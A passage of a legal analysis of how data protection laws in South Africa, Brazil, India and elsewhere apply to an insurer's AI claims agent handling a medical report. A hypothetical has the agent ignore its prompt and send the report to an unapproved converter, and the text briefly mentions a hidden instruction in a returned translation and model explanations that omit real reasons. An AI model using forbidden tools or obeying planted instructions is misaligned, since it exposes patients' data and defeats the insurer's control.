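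That Indian duty covers only data "made available by" the controller. The insurer gave the platform the medical report, but the model produced the note about bone disease that the platform stored, so the duty may not cover the note. A regulator would probably not accept this as a reason to keep the note, because section 8(1) makes the insurer responsible for everything a processor does on its behalf. A contract that requires the platform to erase outputs as well as inputs removes the doubt.

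Under California's privacy law, when a business tells its service provider to delete someone's data, the provider must delete it and tell its own service providers to do the same. The business must also notify any third parties it sold the data to, or shared it with for advertising, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A service provider doesn't have to act on a request that comes straight from the consumer.

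### Where the copies are

An agent holds data in more places than a claims handler does. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents fail, distinguishes the text of the current conversation, records of earlier episodes and outside stores that the agent searches. The companies in the pipeline also keep their own copies.

| Place | What it holds | Who can find her data there | How it goes |
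|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | The claim file and every tool result | The platform | Ends with the task, unless the platform saves it |
| Model provider's cache | Recent prompts in processed form, to save computing them again | Practically nobody, by name | Expires, usually within minutes or hours |
| Model provider's safety records | Prompts and outputs | The provider, by the insurer's account | After a fixed period |
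| Agent memory | Summaries and inferences | The insurer, if each entry carries a customer number | The insurer deletes it |
| Embeddings | Lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, used for searching | The insurer, through a link to the passage | The insurer deletes it separately from the text |
| Logs | Calls, results and often the full text | The insurer and the platform | After the period set in the platform |
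| Translation company | The report and the translation | That company | Under its own policy |
| Hospital agent's memory | The insurer's questions | The hospital | Under the hospital's policy and Turkish law |

If the insurer asks the model provider to delete everything about one patient, the provider can't tell which of the insurer's thousands of calls to the model concerned her, because it doesn't know who the insurer's patients are. Providers usually give each call an identifying number, so an insurer that saves those numbers with the claim can tell the provider which calls to delete. Even then, the provider may refuse to delete its safety records early.

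Embeddings are easy to overlook because they don't look like personal data. Deleting a note from memory may leave its embedding behind, and researchers have shown that software can often rebuild much of a short text from its embedding. Leaving the embedding in place could therefore breach section 14(5) of POPIA, which requires deletion in a way that prevents reconstruction "in an intelligible form". The problem is worse if the translation company has trained a model on the report, because deleting the document does not remove what the model learned from it.

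Agent memory can also hold the wrong person's data. Syed and colleagues list a failure in which an agent recalls a previous user's health data in someone else's session. They rate it "critical", based on their own judgement rather than measurement. The same fault makes an insurer's answer to an access request unreliable. A search for the customer's name will miss a note about "the hip patient in Antalya", and a search for hips may return other people's injuries. The insurer would have to tag every entry with a customer number when the agent writes it, because sorting the entries afterwards means reading them all.

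In its guidance on agents, the PCPD warns that complex data flows can make it hard to find all the data held about a person or trace an error to its source. It advises organisations to choose systems that support access and correction from the start. It also recommends maximum retention periods for conversation histories, caches and long-term memory, a point on which several organisations in Kim's Korean survey were unsure. In its checklist, it tells users to review memory files by hand from time to time and to clean up the operating environment when they uninstall an agent.

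An agent could assemble the reply to her, but a person should review it before it goes out. POPIA applies South Africa's access-to-information rules to health records. Before releasing a health practitioner's record, the head of a company may consult a practitioner if reading it might seriously harm the patient. The discharge summary could contain a diagnosis that nobody has told her about.

### Correcting a conclusion the model drew

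The bone disease is personal data in all three countries, although no doctor diagnosed it. POPIA's definition includes information on a person's physical health, and India's covers "any data about an individual". An Indian insurer could object that section 12 lets her correct only data she consented to have processed, and that she never consented to a diagnosis. The objection is weak because section 8(3) separately requires the insurer to ensure the accuracy of data it is likely to use in a decision about her.

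Under section 24 of POPIA, the South African insurer can correct or delete the information, or give her credible evidence that it is right. If they can't agree, and she asks, the insurer must take reasonable steps to attach a note recording that she requested a correction, "in such a manner that it will always be read with the information". While the insurer checks whether the information is accurate, section 14(6) requires it to restrict the data, which means withholding it from use without deleting it. In India, she must supply only "verifiably authentic" information when she asks for a correction, so a second translation or a letter from her doctor would help.

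To fix the error, the insurer has to delete the note about bone disease and replace both the bad translation and any summary that relied on it. If the translation stays in the file, a model that reads it again will probably draw the same conclusion. When an entry is disputed, the agent may retrieve the passage with the diagnosis and miss the one with her objection, because memory systems often cut documents into passages and retrieve only those that seem relevant. To satisfy section 24, the insurer has to put her objection in every passage that mentions the disease.

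Other parties may also hold the error. Suppose the insurer's agent asked the hospital's agent whether the patient had "a history of brittle bones", and the hospital's agent saved the question. The PCPD identifies this kind of spread as a risk of systems with several agents. The Brazilian insurer must tell the hospital of the correction immediately so that it can make the same change. The South African insurer must also tell the hospital, because the error affected a decision and sending a message is reasonably practicable. Indian law does not expressly require a controller to pass a correction on to another controller. None of the three laws necessarily obliges a Turkish hospital to act on the message.

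### What the insurer has to keep

The insurer is least often able to grant her last request, to delete the file, in full. None of the three laws gives her a general right to deletion. In South Africa she can demand deletion of data that is inaccurate, irrelevant, excessive, out of date, incomplete, misleading or unlawfully obtained, or that the insurer no longer has authority to keep. In Brazil she can demand deletion of data that is unnecessary, excessive or unlawfully processed, or that the insurer processed with her consent. The Brazilian insurer relies on the contract and the exercise of rights rather than her consent, so her strongest argument is that some of the copies were excessive, such as the name on the report it sent for translation.

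Section 14(3) of POPIA goes further and requires a controller to keep any record it has used to make a decision about a person. If no law or code of conduct sets a period, the controller must keep the record long enough to give her a reasonable opportunity to ask for it. Without the record, she could not show what went wrong. When an agent proposes the decision, it is less obvious which record the insurer "used" than when a clerk decides from a file. The hospital's original report is correct, but the agent read the translation, which contains the error. If the insurer kept the original and deleted the translation, it would destroy the only proof of that error.

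The insurer should keep the text that reached the model in the rounds that led to the decision, but section 14(3) does not require it to keep all seven copies. The inaccurate note creates a conflict, because she may ask for its deletion under section 24 while section 14(3) requires the insurer to keep it. The insurer can resolve this reasonably well by restricting the note, which means correcting the working file and moving the old version to an archive that the agent cannot read. Section 14(7) then allows the old version to be used only for proof, with her consent, to protect someone else's rights, or in the public interest.

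Article 16 of Brazil's data protection law requires deletion when processing ends. The exceptions include a legal or regulatory obligation to keep the data, but not the defense of a future lawsuit. To keep the data for that reason, an insurer would have to argue that processing hasn't ended while the claimant can still sue, which is plausible because the purpose of the processing was to settle her claim.

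India's Rule 8(3) requires data and logs to be kept for at least one year, even when a customer asks for everything to be deleted. In an example from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, a customer buys an e-book and deletes her account, but the platform must still keep her order details and payment logs for the year. Rule 6 separately requires logs and data to be kept for a year so that unauthorised access can be investigated. Section 12 lets the insurer refuse erasure while a law requires it to keep the data, so its customer's request has to wait.

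The year may last more than twelve months, because it runs from "the date of such processing" and the Act defines processing to include retrieval and use. If an agent searches its memory in the eleventh month and finds her report, that is a new act of processing, and arguably a new year begins. Storage also counts as processing, so on the most literal reading the year would never end. The ministry can't have meant that, but an insurer that lets agents keep reading old claims will find it hard to say when the period expired.

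The Seventh Schedule lists the purposes of the one-year rule and also governs the government's power under Rule 23 to call for information from controllers. The government can forbid the insurer to tell her about such a request if doing so would harm national security. The list of recipients she gets may therefore be lawfully incomplete, and the state may be able to obtain the data she wanted deleted in the meantime.

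| Copy | South Africa | Brazil | India, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at the translation company | Once the translation is back | Once the translation is back | At once if the insurer's own copy satisfies the one-year rule, otherwise after a year |
| Note in agent memory | When the claim closes, unless the decision relied on it | When the claim closes, unless a legal duty or dispute remains | Out of the agent's reach when the claim closes, deleted after a year |
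| Text the decision relied on | After any period set by law, or a reasonable chance for her to ask for it | When no legal duty or dispute remains | After a year, or later if another law requires |

Insurance rules will often extend the period in the last row by several years. If she sues, the Indian insurer might also cite section 17, whose exemption for enforcing legal claims suspends her rights too. The exemption fits her position better than the insurer's, because she is the one enforcing a claim.

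### Whether a log of every hop helps

She asked who received her report. When an agent picks recipients as it goes, the insurer can answer only if there is a record of each choice. The PCPD recommends that agents log their operations, including times, tools used, data accessed and the reasoning behind decisions. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a fuller record that runs from the source data through each inference and decision to its effects, with one entry for every handoff between agents.

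Such a log is itself a revealing collection of personal data. If it stores the full text of each call, it contains many copies of her medical report, along with the model's reasoning about her bones. She can ask for access to the log, and the insurer has to keep it accurate and secure and eventually delete it. Even after the insurer has removed her report from every other system, the log may still contain the most complete copy.

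Logging less avoids most of this. To answer her question, the insurer needs to log her customer number, the time, the recipient's legal name and country, the kinds of data sent and the number of the call, but not the text. It can keep one copy of the text in a separate store, encrypted with a key specific to her file, and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This makes every backup of that copy unreadable at once, which gives the insurer a good argument that it has met POPIA's test of preventing reconstruction. The remaining log entries are still personal data, because "orthopaedic report, sent for translation" next to a customer number discloses an injury.

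Finding her entries also requires an index. ANPD's drafting team discussed a main index for each person, which the legal opinion describes as a kind of universal search key. An insurer could use it to answer requests in minutes, but any employee or intruder with access could gather everything about her just as quickly. The insurer should therefore restrict who can use the index and not give the agent access to it.

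The insurer's log lists the translation company but not any model provider that company used. To trace the data further, the insurer would need each recipient to report whom it passed the data to, and the hospital has no reason to agree. The South African and Brazilian rules on notifying recipients also cover only those to whom the insurer itself passed the data.

The hardest part is deciding how long to keep the log. POPIA entitles her to know who has had access to her data, without any time limit, but a controller may not keep personal data longer than it needs. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this conflict in 2009, under the directive from which many of these laws borrowed. The city of Rotterdam kept residents' data for years but deleted the list of recipients after one year, and a resident named Rijkeboer asked who had received his data over the previous two. The court held that keeping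 the list for only one year, when the data itself was kept much longer, was not a fair balance unless keeping the list longer would be an excessive burden on the controller.

India's rules could produce the same result as Rotterdam's. After the minimum year, Rule 8(3) requires the controller to erase the logs unless "any other law" requires it to keep them. Insurance rules might require an insurer to keep the claim file for much longer, and section 11 would still entitle the customer to the names of everyone who received it. Section 11 is part of the same Act, so it may not count as another law that requires the insurer to keep the logs. The insurer can avoid the problem by copying the list of recipients into the claim file before the logs expire.

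## Decisions made without a person

Even after the file is corrected, the customer has to challenge the insurer's decision if she wants her hospital bill paid. Some laws help her do so if software made the decision. Suppose the hospital's agent sent the discharge summary with a score of 87 out of 100 for the chance that her bones were weak before she fell. The hospital licenses the software that produced the score from another company. The insurer's agent compares the score with the policy, which excludes pre-existing conditions, and recommends refusing the whole claim. A clerk with forty recommendations in the queue approves the refusal in six seconds.

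### What the three main laws provide

Section 71 of POPIA, as published in the Government Gazette, restricts decisions that have legal consequences for a person or affect her substantially, if they are based solely on automated processing "intended to provide a profile" of her. The profile can concern her health, reliability, creditworthiness or conduct, among other things, so scoring a customer for weak bones counts as profiling. An agent that refuses a claim because the policy expired the day before the accident has not profiled anyone, so section 71 does not apply.

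The insurer may still automate the refusal, because the section makes an exception for decisions connected with a contract. If the decision gives the customer what she asked for, the insurer need do nothing more, so software can pay claims by itself. Otherwise the insurer must take "appropriate measures", which must include a chance for her to make representations and enough information about the "underlying logic" for her to do so. Another exception covers decisions under a law or code of conduct that specifies safeguards, but there is no exception for consent. Section 71 does not require a person to read her representations, so an insurer could pass them to the agent that recommended the refusal. The Information Regulator might well reply that this is not an appropriate measure.

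Article 20 of Brazil's LGPD applies to any decision based solely on automated processing that affects a person's interests, whether or not it involves a profile. The affected person can ask for a review and for clear information about the criteria and procedures. The controller may withhold trade secrets, but ANPD may then audit the system for discrimination. In a journal article, Maranhão, of the University of São Paulo, and co-authors argue that the wording of this right sets Brazil apart from the European Union. Brazil allows such decisions and lets people request a review, while European law generally bans them unless an exception applies, and usually guarantees human intervention when one does.

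In Brazil, software can review an automated decision. The law that Congress passed in 2018 required review "by a natural person", but a provisional measure deleted those words before the law took effect. In 2019 Congress tried to restore the requirement and let the data protection authority (ANPD) adjust it to the size of the company. The president vetoed the provision, arguing that it would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of startups, and reduce the supply of credit.

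India's DPDP Act gives people no right to refuse, contest or receive an explanation of an automated decision. The rights in sections 11 to 14 cover only access, correction and erasure, grievances, and nominating someone to act for them, though some commercial guides also list a right concerning automated decisions. The accuracy duty in section 8(3) covers the data behind a decision but not the decision itself. Rule 13 requires significant data fiduciaries, the controllers with extra duties, to check that their algorithmic software is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. The rule lists software for hosting, publishing, storing and sharing data, among other operations, but does not mention software that makes decisions.

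Indian insurance rules protect a traveller making a claim better than the data protection law does. Under a 2024 circular from the insurance regulator, a health insurer may not refuse a claim without the approval of a committee or a three-member group drawn from it. The rule covers travel insurance, which Indian law counts as health insurance.

### Four other thresholds

Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act applies when a "completely automated" system makes a decision that seriously affects a person's rights or duties. The person can refuse the decision unless the processing rests on consent, a legal requirement or a contract with her, so an insurance customer usually can't refuse. She can still ask for an explanation or a review, and the controller must respond unless it has a justified reason not to. Controllers must also publish the criteria and procedures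 for such decisions.

China's PIPL requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. Under Article 24, a person can demand an explanation of an automated decision that has a major effect on her rights and interests, and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. Unlike the Korean rule, Article 24 has no exception for contracts. The controller must also assess the impact before it uses automated decision-making and keep the assessment for at least three years. Hong Kong's ordinance has no comparable rule.

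Australia's new rule, which applies from 10 December 2026, does not depend on the word "solely". OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026), from the country's privacy regulator, sets out three conditions:

1. The organisation has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it.
2. The decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests.
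3. The program uses personal information about that person.

When a human makes the final decision, the program's contribution is substantial if it is a key factor. In OAIC's examples, a spreadsheet that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline to help staff decide whom to answer first meets this test, but one that only works out a caller's age from a date of birth does not. The insurer's agent does much more than arithmetic, and the law lists a decision about rights under a contract as an example of a significant effect. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty covers decisions made after the start date even if the organisation collected the data earlier.

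The law does little for the customer, however. The insurer must state in its privacy policy what kinds of personal information its programs use, which kinds of decisions they make alone, and which kinds they contribute to. It doesn't have to notify her or explain why it refused her, and the law gives her no right to contest the refusal. The insurer can also leave commercially confidential information about the system out of the policy.

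In California, businesses that use automated decision technology for significant decisions must comply with new regulations from 1 January 2027. *The ADM moment* (Min) lists the duties as a notice before use, an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and an explanation of the outcome. The rules apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that the business uses its output without human involvement. Significant decisions are those that provide or deny financial or lending services, housing, education, work or healthcare. Earlier drafts included insurance, but the final text does not. A refused travel insurance claim for hospital treatment is therefore probably outside the rules, since the customer has already received the treatment and only the payment is in dispute.

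### Whose refusal it is

Under all these laws, the insurer is responsible for the refusal because it is the controller and the clerk acts under its authority. It is harder to tell whether the hospital's software made the decision before the claim reached the clerk.

The European Union's Court of Justice ruled on a similar chain in December 2023. The German credit agency SCHUFA had scored a loan applicant, and a bank had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise, the bank would be responsible for a decision it could not explain, while the agency, which could explain it, would have no duty to.

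If a South African or Brazilian court followed this reasoning, the clerk's approval would not matter, because the automated decision came before it. The customer's claim might still fail, because POPIA probably does not apply to a hospital in Turkey. The wording of section 71 also makes the argument harder, since a score stored on a hospital's computer has no legal consequences until an insurer acts on it. She would do better to argue that the insurer's own decision was solely automated.

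None of the three main laws defines "solely". Section 71 and Article 20 both concern what a decision is based on. If an employee read only the agent's recommendation before clicking to refuse, the refusal was based entirely on automated processing, although on the simplest reading of "solely" that click would take it outside both provisions.

In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, applying European law, found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in deactivating drivers whom its software suspected of fraud, so the decisions were automated. Under South Korean guidance, a purely formal approval likewise does not count as human involvement.

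| Law | If the clerk's approval counts as a human decision | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| POPIA | Section 71 does not apply | A chance to respond, with the underlying logic |
| LGPD | Article 20 does not apply | A review, possibly by software, and the criteria |
| DPDP Act | No right | No right |
| South Korea | Article 37-2 does not apply | An explanation or review, but no right to refuse |
| China | Perhaps an explanation | An explanation and a right to refuse |
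| Australia | The privacy policy lists the decision as one that software assists | The privacy policy lists it as fully automated |
| California | Insurance is not covered | Insurance is not covered |

The insurer's own log would probably settle whether the clerk reviewed the file, because it records when the clerk opened the claim, which documents appeared on the screen and when the clerk approved it. The clerk took six seconds, so the insurer could hardly argue that the clerk had weighed the Turkish medical report.

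### Who explains the score

The insurer has the duty to explain, but the hospital's software supplier has the reasons for the score. Section 71 of POPIA requires the insurer to give the customer enough information to make representations. Telling her only that she scored 87 doesn't do that, because she can't tell whether the software relied on her age, an X-ray or the translation error. If the insurer can't find out, it hasn't met the condition for automating the refusal, and the refusal breaches section 71. In effect, an insurer in South Africa can't automate refusals using a score it can't explain.

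The insurer could have its agent ask the hospital's agent what produced the score, but the hospital does not have to answer and may not know. The software supplier may call the method a trade secret. Article 20 of the LGPD protects trade secrets without specifying whose, so a Brazilian insurer could try to rely on another company's. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on trade secret claims in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian credit check. It held that the person was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, though not necessarily to the algorithm. If the company claimed secrecy, it had to show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh the company's interest in secrecy against her right to an explanation.

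The insurer's agent can explain its own recommendation, but the explanation may be wrong. Researchers have repeatedly found that the reasons a language model gives can leave out something that changed its answer. A better explanation would cite the exclusion in the policy, the score and the translated sentence about brittle bones, all of which the customer can check. She could then reply that the sentence is a mistranslation.

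Australia's rule avoids part of the problem by placing the duty on whoever "arranged for" the program. If an insurer buys a claims agent from another company, the duty falls on the insurer, not on a company that only hosts the software. The OAIC advises organisations to monitor how their suppliers' products use automated decisions, during and after procurement. The rule is harder to apply to the hospital's score, because the insurer did not order it.

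In India the customer can dispute only the accuracy of the data. She could argue that a score of 87 is inaccurate because her bones are healthy. The insurer could answer that 87% was a fair estimate given the information available, and that it allowed for a 13% chance of being wrong. The translation is easier to dispute because she can show that it is false.

### Brazil's consultation

From 6 November 2024 to 24 January 2025, ANPD consulted the public on AI and data protection, including how Article 20 should work. Three of the 15 questions dealt with automated decisions: what counts as "solely" automated, when a person must review a decision, and how much a company can keep secret. ANPD (2025) summarised the answers of 124 respondents, half of them individuals, a quarter companies and most of the rest non-profit organisations. The summary reports respondents' opinions, not ANPD's position.

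Respondents broadly agreed that human participation has to be meaningful. A person who merely endorses the algorithm's result doesn't take the decision outside Article 20, and the reviewer should be able to consider all the inputs and outputs. The clerk would fail that test. They disagreed on most of the other points that matter to the refused claim:

| Issue | One view | The opposing view |
|---|---|---|
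| Must a person carry out the review? | Yes, at least for decisions with serious effects | No, because lawmakers deliberately left it out and software can review decisions |
| Can an intermediate step be a decision? | Yes, if it influences later ones | No, because it has no effect on anyone by itself |
| Can generative AI make such a decision? | It can | No, because it only predicts the next word |
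| Which decisions qualify? | Any that affect a person's interests | Only high-risk ones |

Only two respondents took the first view on intermediate steps, but that view would cover the hospital's score, and it resembles the European ruling on SCHUFA. It would leave the controller to identify which steps in a chain could affect someone. A lawyer could mark those steps on a diagram of a fixed process, but an agent may take different steps for each claim.

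The argument about predicting the next word is weak for agents, because the insurer has connected the model's text to a system that pays or refuses claims. Brasscom (2025), a technology industry association, asked ANPD to begin by distinguishing AI models from AI systems. That distinction helps here because the insurer's system makes the decision, and the model is one part of that system.

Opponents of compulsory human review cited its cost and pointed out that people have biases too. One respondent warned ANPD against creating an expectation that the law does not support. Others suggested a compromise in which human review would be good practice and ANPD would treat it as a mitigating factor when it investigates a company.

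Data Privacy Brasil (2026), a research organisation, pointed out in its comments on a government guide for AI users that there is an obstacle before people can ask how a decision was made. The guide assumes they can tell when software has made the decision, but they can't always. Article 20 gives the insured customer the criteria only if she asks, and because her refusal comes from a company that employs claims staff, she would have little reason to suspect that nobody read her report.

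The rule-making has moved slowly. At the end of June 2026, according to Machado and Vieira, technical staff were still drafting ANPD's response to the consultation. The draft regulation on data subjects' rights also covers Article 20, but it is not in force. On 1 September, ANPD (2026) opened a consultation on its priorities for 2027 and 2028, and the list includes automated decisions. The technical note behind that list (ANPD, 2026) proposes guidelines on the right to review that would cover explanations and human review. Companies may therefore wait until 2028 for an answer. Even then, ANPD would find it hard to use a guideline to impose a requirement that the president vetoed.

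### What a clerk's approval is worth

The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the requests, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the process sped up payments and took place after treatment, so it denied nobody care. The software was a simple matching program. Reviewers might trust an AI agent even more if it wrote a persuasive paragraph for each refusal.

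Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists were right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% of the time when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The errors were planted for the experiment, and radiologists may be more careful with real patients.

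Evidence about agents is thinner. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. People who approve nearly every request can easily miss the occasional one they should refuse. The figure alone doesn't show carelessness, though, because most of the requests may have deserved approval.

People can do better than the insurer's clerk, who had only the recommendation or no time to read anything else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault made the software display some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. They had other information, including what the caller had told them.

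California's regulations turn this difference into a legal test, which an insurer could adopt even though the rules do not cover its claims. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. For the refused claim, the clerk would need the hospital's original report, a reliable translation and enough time to read both. The insurer could make time for this by letting the agent pay straightforward claims alone, as section 71 permits, and sending only the refusals to people. It could also add some deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue to see how many the clerks catch.

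Min argues that privacy law requires human involvement to protect self-determination, not to catch errors. On this view, the requirement remains valid as AI becomes more accurate than people, even though the case for oversight meant to catch its mistakes weakens. If Min is right, even a careful clerk's approval does little for the customer, because the customer takes no part in it. A chance to reply would serve her better. It may also catch more errors, since she knows that no doctor has ever diagnosed her with a bone disease, while the clerk and the agent do not.

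The main laws do not give a customer both genuine human review and a right to an explanation. If the insurer makes the clerk's review genuine, the refusal is no longer solely automated, and the customer loses her right to the underlying logic under section 71 and to the criteria under Article 20. She may still get the data through an access request, but not necessarily the reasoning. Australia's duty may apply even when a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

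It is uncertain how well organisations will comply with the new duty. In October 2025, OAIC checked 23 government agencies that had legal authority to use automated decisions and were subject to an older duty to publish information about how they work. Four disclosed in that information that they used automated decisions, and two others probably used them without saying so there. The public record did not show whether the remaining 17 used them. OAIC has published guidance on the new duty, announced in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). An insurer that follows the guidance will tell customers that software helps decide claims, but a customer whose claim is refused would still have to ask why the software classed her bones as weak.

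## Security failures, liability and fines

The medical report can also reach people who should not have it. Suppose two things go wrong at hop 3, each in a separate claim.

In the break-in example, the agent finds a translation company in a registry, as before, and sends it the report. The company keeps a copy. Three weeks later, an attacker breaks into its servers and copies every document there.

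The misdirected report involves no attacker. The insurer's prompt tells the agent to use only the translation company it has a contract with. The agent instead sends the report, with the patient's name on it, to a free document converter whose name is similar to the company's. The converter returns an error, the agent tries again with the right company, and the insurer pays the claim. The mistake appears only in the log.

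### Who has to keep the data secure

South Africa and India place the security duty on the controller, while Brazil places it on everyone who handles the data. Section 19 of POPIA (Government Gazette text) requires the insurer to take "appropriate, reasonable" measures against loss, damage and unlawful access. The translation company must take the same measures only if a contract requires it to. Section 8(5) of India's DPDP Act requires the insurer to protect data in its possession or under its control, including data that a processor handles for it. Under Article 46 of Brazil's LGPD, the controller and the processor must each take security measures, so ANPD could act against the translation company for its own weak passwords.

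South African and Indian law require reasonable security measures, and Article 44 of the LGPD requires the security that a person can expect in the circumstances, so the insurer doesn't have to prevent every breach. If a skilled attacker got through the translation company's good defences, that company may have done nothing wrong. The insurer is in a worse position, because it let software send a medical report to a company that nobody had checked.

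The misdirected report is the insurer's own failure. Section 19 requires it to identify "all reasonably foreseeable internal and external risks", and a language model choosing the wrong tool is about as foreseeable as a clerk choosing the wrong email address. The insurer relied on an instruction in the prompt when it could have blocked every other tool. Section 19 also requires due regard to generally accepted security practices, and a prompt alone is harder to defend now that Singapore's framework recommends blocking forbidden tools at the system level.

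In 2022 an attacker broke into a database that a contractor, Grapevine, ran for the South African pharmacy chain Dis-Chem, and reached the records of about 3.6 million people. South Africa's regulator issued its 2023 enforcement notice to Dis-Chem. Among other failures, it found that Dis-Chem had no processor contract with Grapevine.

Hiring a security expert doesn't relieve a company of its duty to protect personal data. In October 2025 Australia's Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, to pay A$5.8 million over a breach that affected more than 223,000 people. The court criticised the company for relying too heavily on an outside security firm.

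### Which failures the insurer must report

| | South Africa | Brazil | India, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a notice | Reasonable grounds to believe that an "unauthorised person" accessed or acquired the data | An incident that may cause relevant risk or harm | Unauthorised processing or accidental disclosure, among other things |
| Minimum seriousness | None | Yes | None |
| Time to tell the regulator | As soon as reasonably possible after discovery | Three business days | Without delay, with details within 72 hours |
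| Time to tell the customer | As soon as reasonably possible after discovery | Three business days | Without delay |
| The break-in | Report | Report | Report |
| The misdirected report | Report, on the better reading | Report, unless the insurer can rule out real harm | Report |

In all three countries, the insurer must report the break-in once it learns of it. The misdirected report is harder to classify in South Africa and Brazil.

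POPIA does not define "unauthorised person", but the term should cover the converter's owner even though the insurer's own agent sent the file. A clerk who types the wrong address also sends the email deliberately, and the stranger who receives it still has no right to the contents. Section 20 supports this reading because it allows processing on a controller's behalf only with the controller's knowledge or authorisation. Nobody at the insurer knew about the converter, and the prompt had prohibited its use. The insurer should therefore notify the regulator and the customer, even if nobody opened the file, because the duty also covers data that an unauthorised person has "acquired". If the converter rejected the file and stored nothing, it is doubtful that anyone acquired it, but the insurer would need evidence of that.

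Under this reading, an insurer with stricter rules for its agent will have more incidents to report, which is awkward. If the insurer had let its agent use any tool, it could say that it had authorised the converter and had nothing to report. It would still have a problem under section 19, but the customer might never hear about it.

In Brazil, a security incident can happen without an attacker, because Article 46 requires security measures to prevent accidental situations too. Under ANPD's 2024 regulation, the controller must report an incident if it could significantly affect people's interests and rights and involves at least one listed kind of data, such as sensitive data, financial data, or data about children or older people. The medical report is sensitive data, so the insurer must report the mistake if it could significantly affect the patient. If the converter's owner confirms within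 a day that the file is gone and that nobody read it, the insurer could reasonably decide not to report, but it must still keep a record for at least five years. If the owner never replies, as may happen with a free online tool, the insurer should report.

India's definition of a breach includes "accidental disclosure" that compromises confidentiality, and it sets no minimum level of seriousness. An insurer whose agent handled 100,000 claims a year and misdirected one report in a thousand would have to send 100 notices a year to the Data Protection Board and 100 to customers. The Board might struggle to find the serious cases among the trivial ones. Rule 7 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's rules also requires the insurer to report any findings about "the person who caused the breach". In this case the insurer could name only the people who configured the agent.

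South Africa's trigger for notice also covers only access and acquisition, so an attacker who deletes or alters data without reading it might not trigger a notice, even though section 19 protects the integrity of data too. India's definition of a breach includes accidental alteration and loss of access, and Brazil's regulation covers the integrity and availability of data as well as its confidentiality. Alteration matters in an agent pipeline because errors can pass from one component to the next. An attacker who controlled the translation company could return a false translation, or hide an instruction in it, and the insurer's model would read either one. Darapaneni and colleagues call a failure that spreads like this a "cross-layer cascade", and one of their examples is a poisoned document that leads to an action.

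### How the notice reaches the customer

After the break-in, the customer finds out only if the news passes through several companies:

1. The translation company has to discover the attack. This can take months, because a thief who copies files leaves the originals in place. The South Korean retailer Coupang took about five months to notice the breach it reported in November 2025.
2. It has to work out whose report the attacker took. The report names a patient and a Turkish hospital, but perhaps not the insurer. The account that made the call may belong to the hosting platform, or the tool may not have required an account.
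3. It has to tell the platform or the insurer.
4. If it told the platform, the platform has to tell the insurer.
5. The insurer has to tell the regulator and the customer.

The third step is the weakest. Section 21(2) of POPIA requires an operator to notify the controller immediately, but a translation company without a contract or mandate is not an operator, and section 20 binds it only to confidentiality. Brazil's LGPD does not expressly require a processor to report to the controller, and India's Act leaves this to the contract. At hop 3 there may be no contract, so the translation company may have no legal duty to tell anyone in India or Brazil.

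Even a South African operator risks little under the Act if it fails to report a breach, because the regulator can serve enforcement notices only on a controller, and only a controller commits an offence by ignoring one. Enforcing the platform's duty to report therefore falls mainly to the insurer, through its contract with the platform.

If the translation company doesn't pass on news of the hack, the insurer probably hasn't broken the rules on notices. Brazil's three-day deadline runs from when the controller learns that the incident affected personal data, and Indian controllers must act "on becoming aware". European regulators treat a controller as aware once its processor has told it, and a Brazilian or Indian regulator could adopt the same view. South Africa's test is more objective, because "reasonable grounds to believe" could come from a newspaper report about the hack. The insurer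 could connect that report to its customers only if it had a record of every recipient of their data.

India also has a reporting channel that doesn't depend on the insurer. Since 2022, CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, has required companies to report many kinds of security incident, including data breaches and leaks, within six hours of noticing them. This duty applies to service providers and data centres as well as controllers, so an Indian hosting platform has to report an attack on its own systems to CERT-In, though not to the patient.

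The insurer could learn of the misdirected report more directly, because the mistake happened inside its own system, but nobody may notice. The agent may have written "wrong tool, retrying" in its log, but it is unclear whether an insurer is aware of something that only its software has recorded, since an agent cannot know things on the insurer's behalf in the way an employee can. Still, a regulator could say that an insurer with such a record had reasonable grounds to believe that a stranger had the report. It could also ask why nobody checked, since section 19 requires regular verification of safeguards and India's Rule 6 requires controllers to monitor and review access to data. A simple alert for every call to an unapproved tool would solve the problem.

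Under section 22 of POPIA, the insurer's notice to the customer must describe the possible consequences of the breach, what the insurer is doing about it and what she can do to protect herself. It must also name the unauthorised person if the insurer knows who that is, as it does after the misdirected report. The insurer may delay the notice only if the regulator or a public body that investigates crime finds that it would impede a criminal investigation.

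### Who compensates the customer

Section 99 of POPIA lets the customer sue the controller "whether or not there is intent or negligence" on its part. She can also ask the regulator to sue on her behalf. The court may award compensation for financial loss and for other loss, such as distress, as well as aggravated damages.

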